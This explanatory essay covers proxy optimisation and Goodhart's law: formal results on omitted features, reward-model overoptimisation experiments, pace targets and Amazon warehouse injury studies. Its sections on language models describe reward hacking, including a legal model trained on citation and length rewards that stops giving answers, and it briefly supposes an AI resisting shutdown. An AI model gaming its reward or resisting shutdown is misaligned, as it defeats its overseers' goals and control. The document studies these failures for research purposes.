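# Optimising for a proxy at the wrong speed: how measured objectives diverge from welfare

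## Goals, proxies and the two ways a speed can be wrong

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a person, an organisation or a computer program tries to raise in place of something harder to measure. Schools care about education and track test scores. People who care about their health count their steps, and governments that care how their citizens are faring track gross domestic product. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives all of these examples, along with the citation counts that universities use to judge research. People use a proxy because it is usually related to the thing it stands for, but the two can diverge when somebody tries hard to raise the proxy. In some of these cases the problem is speed. A program hurries people because haste raises its score, or it acts on a signal that arrives within minutes when the result that matters takes months.

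Suppose a school buys a tutoring program to teach fractions to twelve-year-olds. The school wants the pupils to understand fractions and still be able to use them next year. This is the goal, meaning what the people who set up a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. The program cannot observe whether pupils will still be able to use fractions next year, but it can record how many lessons each pupil completes per hour. This figure is the proxy, and the program adjusts its own settings (how long the explanations run, how many practice questions follow, how many right answers a pupil needs before moving on) to raise it. The computed optimum is the combination of settings that scores highest on the proxy. Optimisation pressure is how far and how hard the program searches for higher scores. A program that tries thousands of combinations of every setting applies much more pressure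 than one that compares two layouts of one menu.

Under light optimisation pressure, the school may be pleased with the program. It drops a slow animation and an instruction that every pupil has already read, so the children get through more lessons and learn more. Once there is no more waste to remove, the program can raise lessons per hour only by shortening explanations and reducing practice. Lessons per hour then keeps rising while learning starts to fall. Neth, using a term from earlier work by John and colleagues, calls it proxy failure when maximising the proxy eventually makes the goal go down. Whether learning ever starts to fall depends on what the program can sacrifice to raise lessons per hour.

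Proxies differ in how they relate to the goal. Some cover only part of it, as a fractions test would if the school also wanted the children to enjoy mathematics. Others cover every part but give the parts the wrong weights. Lessons per hour is more loosely related to the goal than either, since nobody wants finished lessons for their own sake and the school only expects them to correlate with learning. Neth calls this a correlated proxy.

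### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about proxies came out of monetary policy. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, but it can target the stock of money instead if that moves in step with national income and prices. The Bank of England's *Does the money supply really matter* says a money figure is of much practical use only if its relationships with income and interest rates are reasonably stable. Early results looked good. In 1970 the economists Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett found quite a stable relationship, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts. Price later judged such equations accurate enough to guide policy, in a paper that Hacche re-examined in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

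The relationships then broke down. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the British experience after a change of approach in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many countries had seen the same thing. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he recalled being struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money a country had chosen as its target, though the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some loss of fit. So he told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark as a humorous aside, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

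Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the point with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, let us suppose, births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might therefore restrict ring sales, but couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation depended on circumstances that the policy changed.

The wording most people now quote came later. Keith Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rephrased this in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* notes that she was writing about examination performance. If everyone expects students to reach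 a certain grade, and most do, an employer can no longer learn much about any one of them from it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) made a stronger claim in a 1976 paper. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He spoke of laws in the plural because both the indicator and the process it measures get worse. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them by each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test, so the scores stopped being evidence of what the children knew, and lesson time was spent on test answers.

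Writers often treat the three claims as one. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) separates two of them by mechanism. On his reading, Campbell's claim is about people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart's is about an inference that fails when the rules change. Goodhart's claim can hold even when nobody cheats, as the couples without rings show. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, though, because Goodhart's later account also mentions people who adjust their behaviour to meet a target and authorities who ignore this so that they can claim success. Strathern's sentence omits the statistical relationship and concerns only how much a user can still learn from a measure.

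Only Campbell's claim includes damage. That difference is the important one for judging whether people end up worse off, because a measure can become useless without hurting anyone. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) allows for both results, describing a metric that people push until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Proxy failure is the harmful result, so Campbell's second law is its closest precursor.

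These are tendencies rather than physical laws. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and pointed to indicators that had held up well, such as the American census and cost-of-living index. His comparison of Chicago's vote counts and census figures suggests that indicators last longer when political decisions don't depend on them. People distrusted the vote counts despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had almost none. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census.

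### Why anyone uses a proxy

The plainest reason to use a proxy is that it is easier to measure than the goal. A good teacher might need to sit with a child for half an hour to find out whether she understands fractions, whereas the program logs finished lessons automatically. *Building less-flawed metrics*, the journal version of Manheim's paper, gives the example of the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended it partly because anyone could find it easily in a citation database. On this reading, the choice of metric depended largely on what data were available.

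Delay is another reason to use proxies. Manheim lists what people want from schooling: satisfaction with life, fitness for a future job market, curiosity and informed citizens. These take years to appear, but schools have to make decisions this term, so they use grades, even though nobody may know how grades relate to the later outcomes. Manheim also counts immediacy among the virtues of a metric, because people learn faster what others expect of them, and late rewards, such as a year-end bonus, may motivate them less. A designer who follows this sensible advice will tend to pick the measure that is available first.

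Sometimes nobody has written the goal down. Neth examines a formal model, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, where people have values but cannot write them down, so they tell an AI system to maximise a proxy. Manheim adds the case of a committee whose members want different things, so there may be no single goal to write down. In both cases a proxy at least allows someone to make a decision. Neth grants this, and so asks when maximising a proxy does harm instead of condemning proxies outright.

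### Whose life, and better in what sense

A goal belongs to whoever set up the system, and reaching it may not be good for everyone else. A school might want high marks for its reputation and get them by making its pupils miserable. Welfare is how well life goes for the people affected. Philosophers usually call this "wellbeing", which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else.

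Philosophers have long disagreed about what is intrinsically good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that a life goes well only to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. The division goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises it and offers a broader classification, but the three kinds are enough to raise difficulties here.

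Suppose a pupil called Ana can take a fast or a slow version of a fractions course. She would enjoy the fast version but finish with a shaky grasp of the subject. The slow one would bore her, but she would end up understanding fractions. Suppose also that the rest of her life will feel equally pleasant either way, and that all she ever wants from mathematics is to be done with it. If welfare is felt experience, the fast version is better for her, because the only difference in how her life feels is one more pleasant term. The fast version is also better if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. The slow version is better if understanding is good in itself and matters more than a term without boredom. If Ana instead cared about really understanding the subject above everything else about the course, the slow version would satisfy her preferences better, but the fast one would still be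 better in terms of felt experience.

People who hold different accounts of welfare can agree on every fact about Ana and still disagree about what was good for her, so more data about her would not settle which ranking is right. They would also measure her welfare differently. A hedonist would ask Ana how she feels, a desire theorist would find out what she wants and whether she got it, and an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would test what she knows. A claim that a system has left people worse off is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people and which measure.

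### A target that is a pace, and a signal that comes too soon

Speed enters in two ways. The first is through a pace target, which is a target stated as a speed, rate, duration or deadline, such as lessons per hour. Most activities have a pace that suits the people involved, often well below the fastest possible, but the system computes a different one. Campbell takes an example from Blau's research on government offices, in which an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff responded with quick interviews that did little for the people looking for work.

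The second is a fast signal, a measure available well before the outcome it stands for. The damage comes from acting on it before the outcome is known. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study, but as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out, that information does not exist yet when they have to accept or reject the paper. Universities that hire on publication record cannot use it either, so they can appoint someone on the strength of results that later fail to replicate.

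The short-run effect of a change is its effect during a typical experiment, and the long-run effect is its effect after months or years. A sign reversal occurs when the two effects point in opposite directions, as when extra hints raise a pupil's quiz scores this afternoon but lower her marks next year. A surrogate is a short-term measure used to estimate the effect of a change on a later outcome. Engagement, a familiar fast signal online, is recorded use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits.

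One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine that the final outcome became known immediately. The editor's problem would disappear, but the employment office's would remain as long as managers kept counting cases, because an interviewer can often already tell the same day that an interview was too short to be useful. Some systems have both faults. Lessons per hour, for example, measures pace, and it is also available a year before anyone knows whether the students remember fractions.

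Many proxy failures have nothing to do with speed. Police departments in some American jurisdictions came under pressure over their "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes that they solve. Campbell reports Skolnick's 1966 finding that a burglar caught in the act there could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that in many cases the man had not committed them. A false confession raised the clearance rate but made justice worse, because it closed the case while the actual burglar was still free. Slower police work would not have removed the incentive to make such deals. The signal was not early either, since whether the man had committed those burglaries was already a fact when he confessed.

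## When maximising a proxy lowers the goal

In the tutoring example, light pressure on lessons per hour helped the pupils and heavy pressure hurt them. Neth sets out a general argument for expecting this. When a program maximises a proxy, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. That outcome is bad, so maximising the proxy is bad. The first premise is a theorem, but the claim that the outcome is bad needs a separate argument, and on that point Neth disagrees with the people who proved the theorem.

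### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world as a list of numerical features, where higher is better. In the school, the features might be finished lessons, clear explanations and practice. All of them use a limited resource, such as a pupil's hour. Raising any feature uses more of it, and a state is feasible only if it uses no more than is available. Each feature also has a minimum value. The goal depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The program moves through feasible states in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can be.

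If this process settles down, every omitted feature is at its floor. If the pupils still did some practice, the program could cut a minute of it, which the proxy doesn't count, and spend that minute on more lessons. This would raise the proxy, so the program could not have reached the maximum. The same reasoning applies to any other omitted feature above its floor.

The proof needs few assumptions. Neth points out that the goal need not include finished lessons, so the theorem also covers proxies that are only correlated with the goal. But the theorem establishes only where the process ends, not how long the program takes to get there, and the goal may rise for a good while first.

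Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity and wellbeing are harder to measure. In the simulation, the goal rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and it eventually fell whichever pair of features the proxy contained. The best feasible state gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, a program that counts only two features raises those to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. People end up worse off only if the total was higher than that to begin with.

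### Worse than the best, or worse than before

Pushing an omitted feature to its minimum is sometimes harmless. Neth gives a case with two features, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The program puts everything into y, and the goal reaches its maximum of 10. This works because each unit of x uses as much of the budget as a unit of y but adds half as much to the goal.

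Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, this roughly means that for any chosen level of the goal, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or takes the goal below that level. They prove that compactness is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee unlimited damage. When it holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will push the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of some omitted feature is low enough.

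Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another, and his main example shows how it is too weak. Let x be happiness and y beauty, let the goal be x + y, and suppose that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20 and neither x nor y can go below zero. The goal is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, the program pushes y down to zero. Since 2^0 = 1, 2^x can then reach 19, so x and the goal both end at about 4.25.

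Neth assumes nothing about the route. The table shows one possible route from the point (3, 3), on which the program uses up the spare budget before taking from y.

| Step | x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.71 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises by the same amount at every step, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress, even though the final quarter-unit increase in x lowers y by two units.

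If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the goal begins at 4 and the program finishes in the same place, where the goal is 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. Compactness holds for both starting points, so it doesn't determine whether maximising the proxy does harm. The floor at zero stops y from falling further in both cases, but it prevents a loss only when the world starts at (2, 2).

The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a lower limit, and proxy failure can surely happen even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps its value between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the program makes the same mistake, but compactness no longer holds.

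Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor whenever the goal is at its highest feasible value, so the computed optimum is never the best state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, and maximising the proxy leaves the goal about 2.4 below its highest feasible value. Neth calls this gap the ideal proxy loss. It is also the most value anyone should give up to measure the goal and maximise it directly.

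Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3), where the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25 and the present one is worth 6, but not at (2, 2). When Actual Balance holds, a program that fully maximises the proxy must leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

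Neth defends Actual Balance by saying that the world is usually at least somewhat well rounded. A university department that counts publications might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This is plausible for a department that already does decent research. It is less plausible for a school where the children were learning almost nothing before the program arrived, since even a bad program might improve on that. We therefore need to check Actual Balance case by case, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem adds that a program that keeps maximising will reach the floor.

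Even when people end up better off than they started, stopping sooner can be much better for them. On a similar route from (2, 2), the program passes through (4, 2), where the goal is 6. If it stopped there, people would gain 2 units, but it carries on and they gain only a quarter of a unit.

### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The model leaves out chance and other people. Manheim and Garrabrant cover both in a list of four mechanisms, which often occur together.

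The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Suppose a school chooses among many tutoring programs by a test score, and each score is the sum of how well the program teaches and luck. If the two vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a program that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better at teaching, and the other 5 points are luck. In general, the expected share of the lead that is real is the variance of the goal divided by the combined variance of goal and noise. The school should still choose the program with the highest score, because in this simple case noise alone never makes the expected goal fall as the proxy rises.

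The extremal mechanism can make the goal fall. A relationship that held over the ordinary range may not hold at the extremes, where a strong search ends up. Suppose that at a pace of p lessons an hour, pupils learn 6p − p² units. A school that has tried one and two lessons an hour has seen 5 and 8 units. A straight line through those points predicts 17 units at five lessons an hour, but pupils would learn only 5. The school's records don't show that the best pace is three lessons an hour. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so measured wind speed no longer predicts damage in the usual way.

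In the causal mechanism, the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place would slow the wind and invalidate the model, even if the planner had understood the wind correctly beforehand. The government that restricted wedding rings to reduce births made a simpler causal mistake, because buying a ring doesn't cause a birth.

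The adversarial mechanism requires somebody else with different aims. In the usual example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, which left more cobras than before. Counting dead snakes more accurately would not have helped, whereas a more accurate test would directly reduce the noise in the school's choice of program.

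### Why very large errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how much harm noise can do depends on how often very large errors occur. They suppose that the proxy equals the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal, and ask how good the options with the highest proxy scores, say the top 1 per cent, really are. Selecting a smaller fraction means applying more optimisation pressure.

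If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, very large errors are extremely rare. The goal keeps rising as selection tightens, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options slowly shrinks towards zero. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, where large errors are more common, the goal rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which occasionally produces enormous errors, the goal rises and then falls sharply, back to the average for an unselected option.

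A small calculation explains the decline. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed to pass a cutoff, the further the errors that pass tend to exceed what was needed. With a proxy cutoff of 3 and the power law from one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, options with a goal value of 1 that pass have an average proxy score of about 4.3. Options with a goal value of 0 need a larger error to pass, and those that do average 5. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores, so searching for still higher scores favours them.

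When the goal and the proxy's error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail and so produces extreme values more often. If the goal does, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top, because the highest scores mostly belong to options that really are exceptional. If the error has a much thicker tail, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

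El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a worrying rule of thumb from this. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply in every case. In one of their examples with two power laws, harm began only when selection reached roughly one option in four million.

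In this model, as long as the error is independent of the goal, a better option is at least as likely to pass a cutoff as a worse one, so the selected options can't be worse on average than options picked at random. They can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the errors with the thickest tails, and the expected goal falls without limit.

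Their simulated recommender shows how such a dependence might arise. A user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already recommended, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score reached 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539 on the goal. So even when proxy and goal correlate well across all settings, the setting that a search selects may score badly on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

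### Over-optimisation in experiments

The best-known measurements come from language models. A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score as a proxy when they train a language model. Checking the result against human opinion is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used the results to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the small models while tracking the gold score.

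The experiments used two methods to optimise for the small reward model's score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces answers with higher scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased, even though the small model's score kept rising.

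For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

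Bigger reward models and more data raised gold scores and reduced their decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Since simple noise would not have produced a decline, something else on Manheim and Garrabrant's list, or a less well-behaved kind of noise, must have caused it. The study's main weakness is that its "goal" was another model's score, so it did not measure anyone's welfare.

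In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one of each pair as the goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, optimising for the proxy first raised the goal reward and then lowered it.

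Their explanation is geometric. Every way of behaving corresponds to a point in a solid with flat faces, and the goal and the proxy each correspond to a direction. A program that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves the goal if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the program reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. The same can happen at each further face. The faces limit the program as the budget does in Neth's example, where the goal started to fall only after the spare resources had run out.

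*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) reports that, in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, performance grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the distance that training was allowed to move the model. Past a certain distance, only more data improves performance, and it does so slowly. If the formula held exactly, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would improve performance by about 40 per cent.

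Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give a clear recent example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 7.2 per cent. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Longer text earned more reward and the answer came last, so the model often reached the limit before answering. This is very close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with tokens as the limited resource and the answer as the omitted feature. But Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the collapse came from the limit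 rather than a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They propose to retest the model with a higher limit.

These results don't show how common proxy failure is outside the laboratory. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong pressure, because the gap between what developers intend and what training produces is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. The 19.3 per cent that Karwowski and colleagues found gives little support for calling it the default, though that figure comes from random rewards in toy worlds, which are a poor guide to commercial systems. The paper's claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported, since Gao and colleagues could draw the curve only because they had a gold score to compare with.

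### Changing the proxy and stopping early

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that it should always contain the features where a little more of the budget would currently improve the goal most. At step 3 in the table, for instance, increasing x takes more of the budget than increasing y, so a person should switch the proxy from x to y. They prove that the goal then improves, provided that the program wastes no resources and stays close to the state for which the person chose the proxy. If the proxy instead contains only the most and the least valuable features at each stage, and the program holds everything else constant, the process reaches the best feasible state.

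The guarantee of improvement holds only if the program moves slowly enough for the current proxy to remain valid until the next check. Between checks, the program can move no further than its speed multiplied by the time between them. If a school measures what its pupils have learned only once a year, its program would therefore need to change its settings far more slowly than one that a teacher checks every week.

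Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out, because they would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters. People use proxies because they can't do that. To reach the best state, the program would also have to hold features steady that nobody can measure. He still accepts that replacing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure, and that several proxies may be better than one, although they can all miss the same thing.

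Early stopping requires less information. Karwowski and colleagues give an exact rule for cases where people can put an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain for each unit of movement falls below a threshold that depends on this angle. The rule prevented a decline in all their experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as the score on any goal within that angle might fall. The guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds the assumed limit. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty ended optimisation sooner without producing a better gold score at any given distance.

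Neth considers a looser version, "chill optimization". People maximise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and try to find a better proxy before starting again. They only need to know whether the goal is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell because parts of the goal may be impossible to measure. A fall may also have a cause unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster. Stopping could be difficult too, since an AI system might resist being switched off.

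Neth briefly mentions that the effects on the goal may be delayed. This is the most serious difficulty for fast signals. Suppose each step in the table takes a month. If people learn the value of the goal immediately, they see it dip in month three and stop at 6.46. If the news takes two months to reach them, they don't see that dip until month five, when the goal has already fallen to 4.25.

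## When the target is a pace

A school whose pupils work through fractions very slowly can reasonably want them to go faster. But "faster" is a risky objective, because the benefit of speed usually rises and then falls, while the number of lessons per hour keeps rising as pupils speed up.

Suppose a pupil called Maya does v lessons an hour and takes in a fraction 1 − v/10 of each. At one lesson an hour, she takes in nine tenths of the lesson. At ten, the screens go by too quickly for her to take in anything. She therefore learns v(1 − v/10) lessons' worth of material an hour.

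| Lessons per hour (the proxy) | Fraction of each lesson learned | Learning per hour (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each extra lesson adds some learning but leaves less time for the others. The gain is larger than the loss up to five lessons an hour, and smaller after that. A program that maximises lessons per hour gives Maya ten, which earns a perfect score but teaches her nothing.

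If the school tested Maya only at one, two, three and four lessons an hour, lessons and learning would rise together, with a correlation of 0.98, and the extremal mechanism could mislead the school. But the gains would shrink with each step (0.7, then 0.5, then 0.3), and anyone who continued the pattern would expect a fifth lesson to add 0.1 and a sixth to subtract 0.1. Real test scores are often too noisy to show differences that small, though, and a program that records only lessons has no learning figures to compare.

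### One pace for different people

Maya is now in a class with Tom, who can't follow as fast a pace as she can. His learning per hour is v(1 − v/6), so he does best at three lessons an hour, where he learns 1.5 units, and learns nothing at six. If each of them works at their own best pace, they learn a total of 4.0 units an hour.

If they have to share a pace, their combined learning is 2v − (4/15)v², which is highest at 3.75 lessons an hour. Maya then learns about 2.34 units and Tom about 1.41, for a total of 3.75. The best shared pace is a little closer to Tom's than to Maya's because his learning falls off more steeply on either side of his best. Together they learn only about 6 per cent less than they would at their own best paces, provided that somebody picks the shared pace by measuring learning. At Maya's best pace, Tom's learning drops to 0.83 units and the total to 3.33.

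Comparing people who work at different speeds doesn't show how a change of speed would affect any one of them. When Maya and Tom each work at their own best pace, Maya goes faster and learns more. A researcher who compared them would correctly report that the faster pupil learns more, but might then advise Tom to speed up, which would make him learn less.

### Amazon's warehouses

For a warehouse worker, the equivalent of lessons per hour is items per hour. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines carry tall shelving units to a work station, where a "picker" takes out the ordered item before the next unit arrives. The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee investigated Amazon's warehouses for eighteen months under Senator Bernie Sanders. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), their report, describes how Amazon tracked workers' hourly rates and idle time. In jobs with numerical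 quotas, Amazon sent automatic warnings to the slowest 5 per cent, and repeated warnings could end in dismissal.

Amazon denies using fixed quotas. In its reply to the committee, it says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving that week. A week's output shows what pace people can manage, but may not show whether they can keep it up safely, because injuries from repeated movement build up over time.

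The investigators interviewed 135 workers, a tiny and self-selected part of Amazon's workforce, so the company's own studies are more useful evidence. Injuries in its warehouses fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level in the early months of the pandemic, and in 2020 Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team examined 42 possible factors in records of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team attributed part of the fall in injuries to Amazon's decision to suspend these warnings in March 2020.

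Soteria asked Amazon to keep the warnings suspended and to try giving workers more flexible time off. Senior leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then calculated how much faster pickers could work before injuries increased. It concluded that they could go from 282 items an hour to 341, but only if Amazon also filled every vacancy, greatly increased unpaid time off and issued many more warnings. This calculation maximises pace and treats injuries only as a limit on it. If the limit is the current number of injuries, those injuries continue even where preventing them would slow work only slightly.

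In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between shelving units. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI's economists and engineers disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. In their data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of workers who averaged 100. They suggested that some people are both slower and more likely to get hurt, a trait they called "frailty". They advised against a trial of the pauses, and Amazon dropped it.

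Core AI's finding could be right about the workers it compared without counting against Soteria's proposal. Fast pickers may be fitter or more experienced, just as Maya learned more than Tom at a higher speed. A picker whose manager wants her to work faster needs to know how her own risk would change. Core AI couldn't follow individual workers over time, and it had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. The team acknowledged that high targets might make people rush, and that some workers might have been slow because they were already injured.

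Soteria's evidence has problems too. Within a few weeks, Amazon stopped monitoring rates, suspended warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. An Amazon economist later testified that he was concerned the team had not accounted for other causes. The Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) has the same difficulty. Injuries rose during the Prime Day sale and the holiday season, when people worked faster, but they also worked longer shifts and many sites were understaffed.

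A small pilot experiment at a warehouse in Washington State in 2021 came closer to testing the work itself. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50 per cent fewer musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons). Their picking rate first fell from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. Someone who judged the pilot by its first weeks would have seen only the drop in picking rate. However, the pilot covered only one site, and it changed how long people repeated a movement as well as how fast they worked.

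Project Elderwand, another Amazon team, tried to find a safe limit directly. It arrived at a maximum of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks, based on the strain that picking puts on the lower back. The average picker made 2,398, or about 266 an hour. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team appears to have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. It also estimated that each additional 100 picks raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. On that figure, removing the 458 picks above the limit would still reduce risk, but only by 3 or 4 per cent.

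Elderwand proposed software that would make people take a break when they worked too fast to stay below a limit of 1,940 picks. Amazon tried it on a sample too small to measure injuries, then abandoned the limit and called the intervention ineffective. An Amazon witness testified that the software couldn't hold workers to the limit. The trial therefore showed that this software failed, but it didn't test what would happen to workers who stayed below the limit.

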